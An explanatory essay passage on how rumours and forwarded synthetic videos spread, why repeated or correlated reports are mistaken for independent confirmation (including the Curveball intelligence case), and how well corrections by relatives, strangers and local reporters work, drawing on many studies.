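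Shortening the reported chain of sources makes it harder to hold anyone to account. If Carla wants to question the policeman, Ben can't say who he is and has to send her to Anna. After ten retellings, she would have to trace the story back through ten people, any of whom might have forgotten who told them. She also can't tell how many people could have distorted the story, so she doesn't know how much to discount it. If it proves false, nobody in the chain has told more than a small lie. Altay and colleagues suspect that this is part of the appeal. Claiming that your own father is the policeman would be slightly more convincing, but your friends could easily catch you out.

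The researchers also modelled what happens over many retellings. Of the 175 people who received a rumour credited to a credible friend of a friend, 79 (45%) passed it on with the same kind of credit. If each person hears the rumour from only one other, this attribution soon disappears. If each hears it from two others, the number of people using the attribution still shrinks, because 2 × 0.45 is less than 1. If each hears it from three, the number grows, because 3 × 0.45 = 1.35. The share of people using it, *p*, then levels off at about 64%, where *p* = 1 − (1 − 0.45*p*)³. Repetition helped Caplow's soldiers to remove errors, but in this model it keeps a mistaken attribution in circulation.

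The participants imagined these conversations, so they had no reputation at stake and no real friend to mislead. The researchers also excluded anyone who refused to pass the rumour on. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people word a retelling than of how often they would retell such a story.

### A forwarded video in a family group

None of these experiments used forwarded video, so applying them to the family with the clip of Kingston's airport is an extrapolation. There is some reason to think the older findings apply online. In Time's *Q&A*, DiFonzo said that people discussing rumours online tend to propose and test explanations much as they do face to face, although the rumours can travel faster and farther. People who actively discuss a rumour can still reach the wrong answer. Spiro and Starbird recall that after the Boston Marathon bombings in 2013, online crowds identified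 innocent people as suspects.

The family meets the first condition if the cousin near the airport is in the group and someone asks her. The other relatives, like the newsgroup debaters, can judge only whether the clip seems plausible, however long they discuss it. The family wants facts more than most groups do because the nephew is about to fly. Even so, the aunt may have forwarded the clip mainly to show concern.

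The family can't easily reach the source of the clip. They can ask the aunt, but she didn't film it, and whoever made it may be several forwards away. Altay and colleagues describe a similar problem on Twitter, now X, where a retweeted post appeared to come straight from its original author, no matter how many people had passed it along.

Video can make the chain of people between an event and a listener seem even shorter than talk can. People who retell a rumour rarely claim to have seen the event, because friends could expose the lie. But when someone forwards a synthetic clip of a ruined airport, relatives feel that they have seen it for themselves, even though nobody in the family has lied.

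An aunt who forwards a fake clip to her family faces few consequences for the mistake, since she can truthfully say she only forwarded what she received. The person who made the clip faces none, at least within the family. If other relatives post the same clip, their posts may also be mistaken for independent confirmation.

The family has time to check, because the flight is on Friday and the cousin can answer within hours if the phone network is working. But forwarding takes seconds, so the clip may reach other groups before she replies. People in those groups may have no relative in Kingston, and a correction posted in the family's group will not reach them unless someone forwards it.

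Participants in the retelling studies shortened their sources even though the best friend asked how they knew. Asking the aunt the same question is a sensible start, but the family would do better to ask who sent her the clip and whether that person can be contacted. If she can't name anyone who was in Kingston, the family should treat the clip as having no known source, however many people they trust have shared it.

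## How reliable is a claim after it has passed through several people?

Even if the aunt can trace her news to someone in Kingston, the message may have passed through four or five people, any of whom could have got it wrong. Hearing it again from another relative helps only if that relative got it some other way. Both problems can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### How errors build up along a chain

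Suppose a claim has only two versions, that the airport is in ruins or that it is intact, and each person who passes it on repeats what they heard with probability 0.9 and otherwise says the opposite. The first person to hear it from an eyewitness gets the truth 90% of the time. The next person gets the truth if both speakers repeated the message correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both reversed it, since the second mistake cancels the first (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The total probability is 0.82.

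A shortcut for longer chains is to track the chance that the message is right minus the chance that it is wrong. After one link, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Each further link multiplies it by 0.8, so after five links it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Since the two chances add up to 1, the message is right with probability (1 + 0.33)/2, or about 0.66. In general, if each link is correct with probability *p*, the message is right after *n* links with probability (1 + (2*p* − 1)ⁿ)/2.

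| Links | Each link 99% reliable | Each link 90% reliable | Each link 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 98% | 82% | 68% |
| 5 | 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 10 | 91% | 55% | 50% |

At 50%, the listener might as well toss a coin.

*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, by the economists Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), contains the same formula. It cites a study of online memes in which users reposted one meme more than 470,000 times and changed it about 11% of the time. Most changes of wording don't reverse a claim, so 90% per link is probably too pessimistic for simple news. A forwarded video barely deteriorates, since each copy is identical. The formula applies better to what people say about the video, such as where someone filmed it or whether it originally had an AI label.

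Hearing a claim through many independent chains can make up for their length, but the number of chains needed grows quickly with each link. If each link is 90% reliable, every extra link multiplies that number by about 1.56 (1/0.8²), so ten extra links multiply it by about 87. If half the messages are also lost at each step, every extra link multiplies it by twice as much, about 3.1.

Even this assumes that the listener knows how often people make each kind of mistake. Suppose 10% of people who hear that the airport is intact say it is in ruins, while only 2% make the opposite mistake. After 20 links, 77% of messages will report ruins even if the airport is intact. But if only 5% of people make the first mistake, the other rate stays at 2%, and the airport is in ruins, about 78% of messages will say so. A family that hears ruins reported in 77% or 78% of messages can't tell whether the airport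 is intact, however many messages it collects. Jackson and colleagues prove a general version of this result: if listeners are even slightly unsure of the ratio between the two kinds of error, what they can learn shrinks to nothing as chains grow longer, even with unlimited independent sources.

In their proof, the listener has every other advantage, including perfect reasoning and errors that are independent of one another. The proof also explains how reasonable people can still disagree after much discussion, since only those close to the original sources can learn the truth.

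Hearing nothing is also some evidence that the airport is intact, if people pass on news of damage more readily than news that all is well. To use that evidence, the family needs to know roughly how many messages could have reached them.

Listeners can learn more if they know how many people each message has passed through, because they can then see how messages change as people pass them on. Source shortening hides the number of people involved.

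### Three reports, or one report three times

Suppose the family initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the airport is in ruins, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a relative is four times as likely to report ruins if the airport is in ruins as if it is intact. The report then multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

If three relatives independently report ruins, each report multiplies the odds by 4, bringing them to 64 to 9, or about 88%. If all three are repeating the same clip, the second and third reports add nothing, and the family should stay at 31%, though it would reach 88% if it mistook the reports for independent ones.

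Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites this example and runs the same risk of double-counting when it weighs evidence about consciousness.

Most sources fall between full independence and exact copying. Suppose five friends each estimate how many days the airport will stay closed, and the family averages their answers. Averaging helps because one friend's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, but it helps less if they all read the same article and make similar mistakes. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the friends' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the estimates are equally accurate, the average of *n* of them is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent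 ones.

With a correlation of 0.8, five friends count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent sources. Even a million such friends would count as less than 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, five friends would count as about 2.8. The family therefore gains more by asking someone who gets their information elsewhere than by asking another member of the same circle.

Correlation also makes a unanimous mistake much more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. In simulations with a correlation of 0.2 in the variables that determined whether each adviser was right, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 67. Asking several chatbots the same question could carry this risk if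 they share training data.

### How easily a rumour seems confirmed

Reporters often look for a second source before publishing. Spivey (2017), in *Fake News and False Corroboration*, simulated how often this test would fail when a rumour had only one origin. One person in a network of 100 started the rumour. At each step, the program picked someone who had heard it and had them tell one of their contacts, but no pair could share it twice.

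After 100 transmissions, about a quarter of the people had heard the rumour from at least two others, so each could have believed that a second source had confirmed it. This proportion hardly changed with the number of contacts people had, but it rose from about 10% after 50 transmissions to 60% after 200.

Spivey then treated the best-connected person as a reporter who would publish after hearing the rumour from two people. In networks with random connections, the reporter published in 35% to 58% of runs. In scale-free networks, where most people have few contacts and a handful have very many, the reporter published in 87% to 93% of runs. The reporter in these scale-free networks often knew more than 85% of the others, so almost anyone who spread the rumour might tell the reporter. Spivey says social networks are more like the scale-free kind.

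The simulated reporter's many contacts, usually an advantage, also brought more copies of the same story. The reporter never asked either source how they knew, but a real one who asked might discover the common origin. The results show how weak the two-source rule is when a reporter only counts sources, but they don't estimate how often newsrooms make this mistake.

### Curveball

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile laboratories. After the war, investigators found no evidence of these laboratories. The belief had come mainly from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who turned out to have made up his account. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report, reconstructs what went wrong.

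Curveball spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his statements to a Pentagon agency, the Defense HUMINT Service. Between January 2000 and September 2001 that agency sent out almost 100 reports from him. In October 2002 an official intelligence estimate attributed its finding about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Three other people had mentioned such facilities, but each had supplied only one report. Intelligence officers had already judged one of the three a fabricator, yet analysts used his report because nobody had withdrawn it. Another took back his claim after the invasion.

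The commission also found that in the short intelligence articles the president received each morning, "a daily drumbeat of reports on the same topic" seemed to confirm a claim even if every report came from the same person.

Spivey says the CIA, British intelligence and the *New York Times* mistook one another's versions of Curveball's story for confirmation. According to the commission, however, the other three informants were separate people, and the problem with at least one of them was dishonesty. But officials did mistake many reports for a broad range of sources. One CIA division chief heard over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator and thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence.

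Some of the supposed confirmation also had little bearing on the claim. A CIA official objected that it showed only that Curveball had been to the site he described. He could have been there whether or not anyone was making weapons. Evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false doesn't change the odds that it is true.

Doubts about Curveball's story disappeared as it was passed on. The German officer who supervised the case told the Los Angeles Times, in *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, that his service had always told the Americans the claims were "not proven". In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that the eyewitness account "has been corroborated by other sources", according to a transcript published by CBS News. Nobody had told Powell about the doubts. The Defense HUMINT Service thought checking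 Curveball was the analysts' job, but the analysts had no direct access to him. A long chain of professionals can therefore fail much as a chain of relatives can, if each person assumes someone else has checked the claim.

### Do people notice that sources are shared?

People have good reason to take agreement seriously. In six experiments with 1,197 British participants, people judged informants who agreed with one another to be more accurate and competent, but less so when the informants were systematically biased (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025, *How wise is the crowd*). Noticing that agreement comes from a shared source is a harder test.

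Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 Americans made-up news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles citing four different experts, and another read four optimistic articles all citing the same expert. A third group read only one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

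Compared with the third group, citing four experts raised the average rating by 15 points and citing one expert four times raised it by 13, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most participants could remember which experts the articles had cited, so forgetting didn't explain the result. The pattern was similar when students rather than journalists had supposedly written the texts.

In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources would be more believable than articles with a shared source. Even these people's ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions. But this comparison involved only 79 people, and their ratings were six points higher for articles with different sources, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest discount for shared sources.

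People were much better at discounting repeated reports from one source when the claim was something an eyewitness could see. In an experiment about a bear at a school, confidence rose by 23 points when several students said they had seen it, but by only 4 when one student was cited repeatedly. A claim that an airport is in ruins is more like the bear claim than one about the Japanese economy, because a witness can see the damage. Relatives may therefore discount repeated reports sensibly if they know that all of them come from one person.

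Later studies suggest that people do discount claims repeated from a single source, but often not enough. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten social media posts supporting genetically modified crops. The posts came from different news outlets and cited either a different expert each time or always the same one. Confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups at first, but as more posts appeared, it kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment with posts opposing the crops produced a similar pattern.

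*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* tested 78 American adults on 60 real claims and found that most were insensitive to whether people had reached a consensus independently. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% of those participants consistently favoured independent agreement.

Some of this apparent error may be reasonable. Four journalists who quote the same economist may each have checked her record and found her reliable. Participants in earlier studies gave similar reasons for trusting a frequently cited source. The inference fails if the people repeating a claim did no checking. More than 80% of the climate-denial blogs in one survey relied on a single self-described polar bear expert who had done no relevant research. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports that explaining how the original sources had used evidence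 reduced the illusion.

Economists study a closely related mistake called correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping evidence as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to someone who combines their own judgement with an AI system's advice. If both draw on the same information, the person learns less from the advice than they think and counts the shared information twice.

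The task was probably easier in these experiments than it is in a family group, because participants could see who each article or post cited, whereas a forwarded clip usually arrives with no record of its origin.

### When a whole group can learn the truth

People in a network both listen and speak, so an opinion can return to the person who started it. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. Everyone starts with an estimate, such as how many days the airport will be closed. In each round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, possibly including themselves. In symbols, *p*(*t* + 1) = **T***p*(*t*), where *p*(*t*) lists everyone's estimates in round *t* and the table **T** lists the weight each person gives to each estimate.

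If everyone is connected, directly or indirectly, and the estimates don't cycle forever, the group will eventually agree. Its final estimate is an average of everyone's first estimates, weighted by each person's influence. People in the model never account for hearing the same information again.

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied when people who repeatedly average their contacts' estimates would reach the truth. They assumed that each person's first estimate is independent and has no systematic bias. As the group grows, its final estimate approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero, which lets individual errors cancel out.

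Suppose the aunt exchanges news with 12 relatives who don't talk to one another. Each relative gives equal weight to the aunt's estimate and their own, and she gives equal weight to all 13 estimates. Her influence on the family's final estimate is 13/37, or about 35%. If her first guess is ten days too high, that error alone raises the final estimate by 3.5 days. With 1,000 people arranged the same way, her influence would still be just over a third, so enlarging the group would hardly help. If everyone instead sat in a large circle and listened equally to themselves and their two neighbours, they would all have equal influence, and each person's share would shrink as the group grew.

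A small group can have the same effect as the aunt if everyone pays it some attention, even indirectly, and that attention does not fade as the network grows. Golub and Jackson found that how quickly a group agrees has no necessary connection with whether it reaches the truth.

Their result depends on the first estimates being independent and unbiased. If everyone begins with the same fake clip, even a perfectly balanced network will agree on the wrong answer. The model also fixes how much weight each person gives to others' views, so nobody stops listening to a relative who is often wrong. Caplow's soldiers did stop listening to people who were often wrong.

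In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) added an AI system to DeGroot's model. The system learns from people's beliefs and gives them a combined answer, which affects the beliefs it learns from next. If it updates too quickly, no reasonably broad range of ways to weight its training data reliably improves learning across different networks, because the system keeps learning from opinions it helped to create. Separate local sources, such as newspapers that draw on people who know a particular subject, do improve learning in the model, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. These results are mathematical, and nobody has yet tested them against data on chatbot use.

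### Copies that cost almost nothing

People faked corroboration long before AI, but making one person's claim seem to come from many people used to take work. Someone who wanted ten convincing witnesses had to recruit them or write ten different accounts, and those who reused the same wording were often caught. A language model can now write thousands of versions in different styles, so different wording is weak evidence that accounts come from independent sources.

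*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, adapt to each community and appear to agree independently. The paper points out that crowds make good judgements only when their members judge independently. Fabricated posts can also enter the data that companies use to train chatbots, so a person who asks a chatbot about a claim may get the same claim back and take this as confirmation.

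Suppose the chance that many strangers will post about a ruined airport is 90% if it is in ruins and 45% if it is intact, because someone might generate the posts. Seeing the posts only doubles the odds that the airport is in ruins, which raises the family's estimate from 10% to about 18%. If producing more posts takes almost no effort, ten thousand may be no stronger evidence than ten.

There is less evidence that such campaigns change what people believe. Schroeder and colleagues note that in Russia's human-run 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could remove some of the limits on human operators, but much of their paper is about what might happen. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risks for Africa, predicts that effective campaigns will combine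 AI with people because campaigns still depend on local networks.

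## Do friends and family correct each other, and does it work?

An operator can use AI to invent thousands of fake people, but they can't easily join a family's WhatsApp group. If a false clip gets into the group anyway, a member usually has to challenge it, because WhatsApp encrypts messages and professional fact-checkers can't reach these groups at scale. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) point out in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* that the job of correcting false content increasingly falls to ordinary users.

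Whether social correction works depends on four separate outcomes. In the Kingston family, these are whether the cousin says that the airport clip is fake, whether the aunt who forwarded it replies, whether she and the other relatives believe the cousin, and whether someone passes the correction on to the other groups that have seen the clip. Most studies measure only one or two of these outcomes, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. The aunt might believe the cousin but be too embarrassed to reply, or she might thank the cousin and still believe the clip.

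### Why people stay silent

People generally say they would correct a mistake. In *Dynamics of social corrections to peers sharing COVID-19 misinformation on WhatsApp*, Vijaykumar, Rogerson and colleagues (2021) asked 726 Brazilian WhatsApp users how they would respond to a false message about COVID-19. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their agreement averaged 3.90 for correcting the sender, 3.73 for correcting the message in front of the whole group, and 2.22 for doing little or nothing.

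Interviews suggest that people often don't act on these intentions. *Misinformation in WhatsApp Family Groups* (Malhotra, 2023) is based on interviews with 26 people aged 18 to 26 in Delhi, mostly from middle-class families. Their extended family groups had about 30 to 100 members. Several felt a duty to correct relatives who shared falsehoods, but they rarely saw people their own age do it.

Respect for elders was one reason the interviewees did not correct relatives. One woman's relatives had told her that she was too young to understand. Another woman expected that distant relatives would take offence and that her parents would hear about it and be upset. The interviewees also avoided politics and religion. One man's uncle forwarded a claim that candles lit at the request of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, would produce a beam of light that killed the coronavirus. The nephew did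 not correct him because the claim touched on both subjects.

Some people saw no point in correcting a person who wouldn't listen, and others missed false messages because their group chats were so busy. People found it easier to correct parents, or uncles they often talked to. One man didn't want distant relatives to think he appeared in the group only to post corrections. This reluctance is a problem for large family groups, where most members are distant relatives.

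British people had similar worries, though they talked less about age. *Misinformation Rules!?*, by the communication researcher Andrew Chadwick, describes a project that interviewed 102 members of the public in 2021 and 2022. Many of them kept quiet to avoid conflict. One mother belonged to a WhatsApp group of about 30 school parents, and when somebody posted an anti-vaccine message, nobody replied and the subject changed. She called this cowardly, but she hadn't wanted to object in front of so many parents. Each person who stays silent also makes it harder for the next person to speak, because silence starts to look like the rule.

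Speaking up could go badly too. A man told a friend that he was out of his mind to believe a story about microchips in vaccines. The friend said he had to go. They stayed close but no longer discussed vaccines. When a member of another interviewee's group shared something misleading about Brexit, she and her friends messaged one another privately to agree on a response and choose some news sources, then replied in the group.

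Chadwick's team also looked at groups that set rules for themselves, a subject 33 of the interviewees discussed. A rule agreed in advance might make a correction feel less personal, but interviews can't show whether such rules reduce the number of false messages.

People who do correct an older relative often do it indirectly. *Facing Falsehoods* (Malhotra and Pearce, 2022) uses the same Delhi interviews to show how. Some interviewees posted an alternative explanation from a credible source, some warned relatives about common tricks in false messages, and some raised the general topic without mentioning the message. These methods protect the relative's dignity, but a hint is easy to miss. If the cousin says only that many fake hurricane videos are going around, the aunt may not realise that the remark is about the airport clip.

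A private message to the aunt would be clearer and almost as polite, but the other relatives would still believe the clip. The cousin could tell the aunt first and let her post the correction. None of these studies tested whether people who get that chance post one.

### Who corrects whom in public

Posts on Twitter are easier to study than private messages. Hannak, Margolin and colleagues (2014), in *Get Back! You Don't Know Me Like That*, collected replies from 2012 and 2013 that linked to one of three American fact-checking sites. About half came from strangers and just under 30% from "friends", meaning only that the two accounts followed each other. Strangers' corrections typically came from ordinary users, were addressed to people with tens of thousands of followers, and were often about politics. Friends usually had similar numbers of followers to each other.

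In the study, most replies that corrected someone with a link to a fact-checking site got no response, though friends were over three times as likely to get one as other users. The study didn't count corrections without a link. It therefore probably missed most of the corrections that friends make, since few people cite a fact-checking site to tell a friend that they have a date wrong.

### What the 73% figure means

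The best-known evidence that friends are better at correcting people comes from a 2018 study by Drew Margolin, Aniko Hannak and Ingmar Weber. They found 229 exchanges in which someone tweeted a falsehood, another user corrected it, and the first person replied. People accepted 73% of corrections from mutual followers and 39% from strangers, as Poynter (2017) reported when the study first appeared.

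These percentages leave out everyone who didn't reply. According to 1cademy's *Political fact-checking on Twitter* (2021), a set of study notes on the paper, people replied to mutual followers 44% of the time and to strangers 24%. If those rates apply to the corrections in the sample, 100 corrections from mutual followers and 100 from strangers would turn out roughly as follows.

| Result of 100 corrections | From mutual followers | From strangers |
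|---|---|---|
| The person replies and accepts | 32 | 9 |
| The person replies but doesn't accept | 12 | 15 |
| The person doesn't reply | 56 | 76 |

Mutual followers look even better by this count, with 32 public acceptances against 9 for strangers. But we don't know whether the people who stayed silent believed the correction. If none of them did, mutual followers persuaded 32% of the people they corrected and strangers persuaded 9%. If all of them did, mutual followers persuaded 88% and strangers 85%. The study therefore shows that people admit a mistake more often when a mutual follower corrects them, but it doesn't show whether they also change their minds more often.

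In Cornell University's *Twitter followers use friendships to fight fake news*, Margolin says people admit mistakes when friends correct them because they don't want to look foolish in front of friends and care less about what strangers think. That gives them a reason to concede in public even if they haven't changed their minds.

Friends also choose whom to correct. Malhotra's interviewees corrected only the relatives they thought would listen. If Twitter users did the same, their corrections would have a high acceptance rate partly because they avoided people unlikely to listen, and the rate would fall if they corrected everyone. Friends and strangers may also correct different kinds of claim, and people in the study were less willing to accept corrections about politics.

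Two other results in the notes make it harder to conclude that friendship is why people accept corrections. People accepted corrections most often, 79% of the time, when the corrector followed them but they didn't follow back. And when the researchers repeated the study with tweets from 2015 and 2016 that weren't limited to politics, people accepted 91% of 465 corrections, according to 1cademy, compared with 59% in the first sample. That gap suggests that the acceptance rate depends heavily on which exchanges researchers collect.

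### An experiment with invented acquaintances

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by randomly assigning who corrects whom. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*. They ran twelve Twitter accounts that looked like ordinary American men, half Democrats and half Republicans. They found users who had shared one of 11 political articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false, and used the accounts to send them a polite public reply with a link to the fact-check. For a random half of these users, the account had followed them and liked three of their tweets a day earlier.

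The researchers attempted 1,586 corrections and delivered 1,456. They counted a user as engaging if the user replied to the correction, liked it, shared it or deleted the original tweet. Among users who received a correction from their own side, the earlier contact raised engagement by 6.6 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points. Without the earlier contact, belonging to the same party made a difference of only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

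The experiment shows that a slight connection makes people more likely to respond to a correction, though the response may be to argue back. The earlier contact raised negative responses by 5.2 points and positive ones by 1.4. Only the increase in negative responses was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show whether the two increases differed.

Nearly 18% of corrections failed to arrive when an account from the opposing party had first followed the user, compared with 4% to 6% in the other conditions. The researchers think many of these users had blocked the account. In an analysis that adjusted for users the corrections didn't reach, contact raised engagement by 5.3 points across both parties.

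Two follow-up surveys, with 808 and 948 people, asked participants to imagine receiving such a correction. In the combined results, earlier contact raised the share who said they would reply by 9.3 points, and shared party raised it by 5.1 points. The absence of a party effect on Twitter may therefore partly reflect the small sample there.

In another survey, 1,606 people imagined receiving either a correction or an ordinary friendly reply. They felt more obliged to answer if the sender had followed them, and the increase was about the same for both kinds of message. The effect seems to come from ordinary manners, which also apply between relatives. The aunt will probably answer her cousin because ignoring a cousin is rude, so her answer will be weak evidence that she believes the cousin.

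Martel and colleagues tested a very weak relationship. A stranger who recently followed a user shares no history with them and is unlikely to meet them. A relative might have a much larger effect, but researchers can't randomly assign family relationships.

### What onlookers believe

A correction also reaches people who didn't make the mistake. In the Kingston family, a dozen relatives will read the exchange, but only one of them forwarded the clip. The others have less pride at stake, so they may be easier to persuade.

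Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard tested how corrections affect onlookers in India. In 2019 they showed people screenshots of invented WhatsApp chats in which one user posted a rumour, such as a claim that cow urine cures cancer. In some versions a second user objected. In *“I Don’t Think That’s True, Bro!” Social Corrections of Misinformation in India* (2024), they report that corrections substantially reduced belief in the rumours among about 5,100 participants.

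A bare objection worked about as well as one that cited a source. In ThePrint's *Fake news is here to stay. But it can be countered easily*, the two researchers explain that some correctors cited India's election commission or a fact-checking service, while others wrote only "I don't think that's true, bro." In the published paper, adding a source did help in a minority of cases.

This is encouraging for families, since anyone can express doubt and few people have time to research every forwarded message. But Badrinathan and Chauchard warn that an objection without evidence could also make people disbelieve a true story, and that political operators have reason to "correct" accurate information. *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) notes that a comment disputing a post is a correction only if the post is false. A relative who answers every alarming video with "that's AI" would also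 talk the family out of believing genuine footage.

Altay, Andı and colleagues found much weaker effects in 2021. They showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and Britain nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants saw short comments correcting four of the false posts, with or without a link to a news organisation's fact-check. Participants then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 3.

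The comments lowered ratings of the false claims by between 0.01 and 0.16 points. The only statistically significant reduction of the six was in India, where comments with links lowered belief by about 11%. British participants already hardly believed the false claims, so corrections could lower their ratings only slightly. Links made no significant difference overall, even though the preview showed the fact-check's title and source.

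Both studies found that a source adds little to a correction, but they differ on how much effect corrections have. The setting may be one reason. A doubt raised in a small chat may look like the view of someone in the group, while a comment under a Facebook post comes from nobody in particular. The studies also used different rumours, and no study has compared the two settings directly.

In both experiments the corrections came from strangers, so the results are poor evidence about whether relatives have special influence. They do suggest that a correction can do some good without personal trust, and one from a relative might do more.

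### Passing the correction on

Suppose a clip reached another group through three people, each of whom would pass on a correction half the time. The correction would reach that group one time in eight (0.5³).

In *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022) found that users reshared messages debunking false claims at higher rates when the messages came from someone close to them or someone who generally shared their politics. These included messages available from tiplines, the accounts to which people forward doubtful content for checking. Voice messages attracted more interest than text or images and were better at correcting beliefs.

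So the aunt may be the best person to spread the correction, because she knows where she sent the clip and the people there know her. The result about politics is less reassuring, because a debunking message is most needed among people who disagree with whoever wrote it. If voice messages work better because listeners recognise the speaker, that advantage may shrink as voice cloning spreads.

Corrections don't reliably stop a rumour that is already spreading widely. Martel and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which people were more likely to delete a rumour they had reshared if someone had commented with a link to a fact-check, but large rumours kept spreading anyway.

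The available evidence on whether being corrected makes people more careful isn't encouraging. An experiment that Martel and colleagues cite found that corrected users later shared more slanted and more toxic content. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no detectable improvement after public fact-checks written by other users. Those corrections came from strangers. In 2017 Margolin told Poynter that following people's tweets for months after a correction would be a useful next step, but there is still no clear evidence on whether a friend's correction has a lasting effect.

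### Corrections of synthetic media

Almost everything known about social correction comes from studies of written rumours and articles. There appears to be no published experiment in which a friend or relative corrects a synthetic image, recording or video. Field experiments of any kind are rare. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) notes that almost all research on correction relies on questionnaires, crowdsourcing or laboratory simulations. Martel and colleagues published their field experiment in 2025, but ran it several years earlier and used false articles.

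Synthetic video may be harder to correct. *Can deepfakes manipulate us* cites two experiments in which people found misinformation more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text or as text with a photo. In another, a deepfake of a politician damaged people's opinion of the politician even though they didn't find the video credible. A correction could therefore convince a relative that a clip is fake without undoing the impression it made.

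Experiments with warnings had similar results. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* found that deepfakes influenced participants' judgments of whether a person was guilty of a crime, even when participants had been warned that the video was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that adding a voiceover that undermined the supposed witness in the video didn't make the warning work better. These warnings came from the experimenters. A warning from a relative might work better, but the video might still influence people.

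*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed 106 of the most-liked comments on a tweet that used an AI-generated recording to accuse the commander of Sudan's army, General al-Burhan, of orchestrating an attack on civilians. Only about 10% suggested the recording might be AI-generated, while 37% expressed distrust of the source. People who rejected the recording mostly did so because it conflicted with their politics. They happened to be right, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine recording, and readers who didn't share their politics had little reason to listen.

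The social corrections in these experiments were either unsupported expressions of doubt, links or references to an authority. None came from someone the recipient knew who had gone to look, as the cousin in Kingston could.

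## Can local news check information for a community?

Local newspapers and broadcasters can check information in person for a whole town, if they still have reporters to send. For example, a family with no cousin in Kingston can still get a firsthand account if a local reporter has been to the airport.

### What a reporter nearby can do

A distant fact-checker usually has to work from the clip and whatever else is online. In October 2026 Lead Stories rejected a supposed security-camera video of a bull shark in a canal in Cape Coral, Florida. Meta had labelled the clip as AI-generated on Instagram, and one detector rated it 85.4% likely to be AI-generated. Its creator had also admitted in a disclaimer on TikTok and Facebook that the video was fake, so checking it didn't require a visit to the canal.

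The facts behind a clip can be harder to establish from far away. A month earlier, Lead Stories examined a video that claimed to show a nine-year-old girl being beaten on a Florida school bus. It found that the video was partly AI-generated and used photographs from unrelated cases, but it did not verify the children's names. A reporter who covers the school district would know which official to call and could talk to parents at the bus stop.

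Local reporters also have more to lose if they get something wrong. Poynter quotes Tim Franklin, who founded the local news programme at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, on the small, independent owners whose papers have been closing. They tended to live in the places their papers covered, and Franklin says people trusted them. Living there also gave them a reason to be careful, because they might have to face readers who were angry about a mistake.

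This kind of accountability is limited in practice. Only 23% of Americans have ever spoken with a local journalist, according to Pew Research Center's *Local News Fact Sheet* (2026). Newspapers may also leave errors uncorrected. The journalism researcher Scott Maier asked people named in newspaper articles to check the articles for errors, and reported in 2007 that ten American dailies had corrected fewer than 2% of the articles with factual mistakes.

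Fact-checkers outside a community depend on its local reporters too. Lead Stories rejected a video of golf carts swerving into traffic in Naperville, Illinois, partly because there were no credible reports of the incident. Suppose a clip seems equally likely to be real or fake, and local media would report a real incident 90% of the time. If they report nothing, the chance that the incident happened falls from 50% to about 9%. In a county where local media would report it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 44%. When a newspaper closes, a lack of reports is therefore much weaker evidence that a clip is fake.

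### One recording, from tip to finding

In January 2024, people shared a recording in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Someone had emailed it to three staff members. According to the police, one of them sent it to a student who would spread it quickly, and it also went to news organisations.

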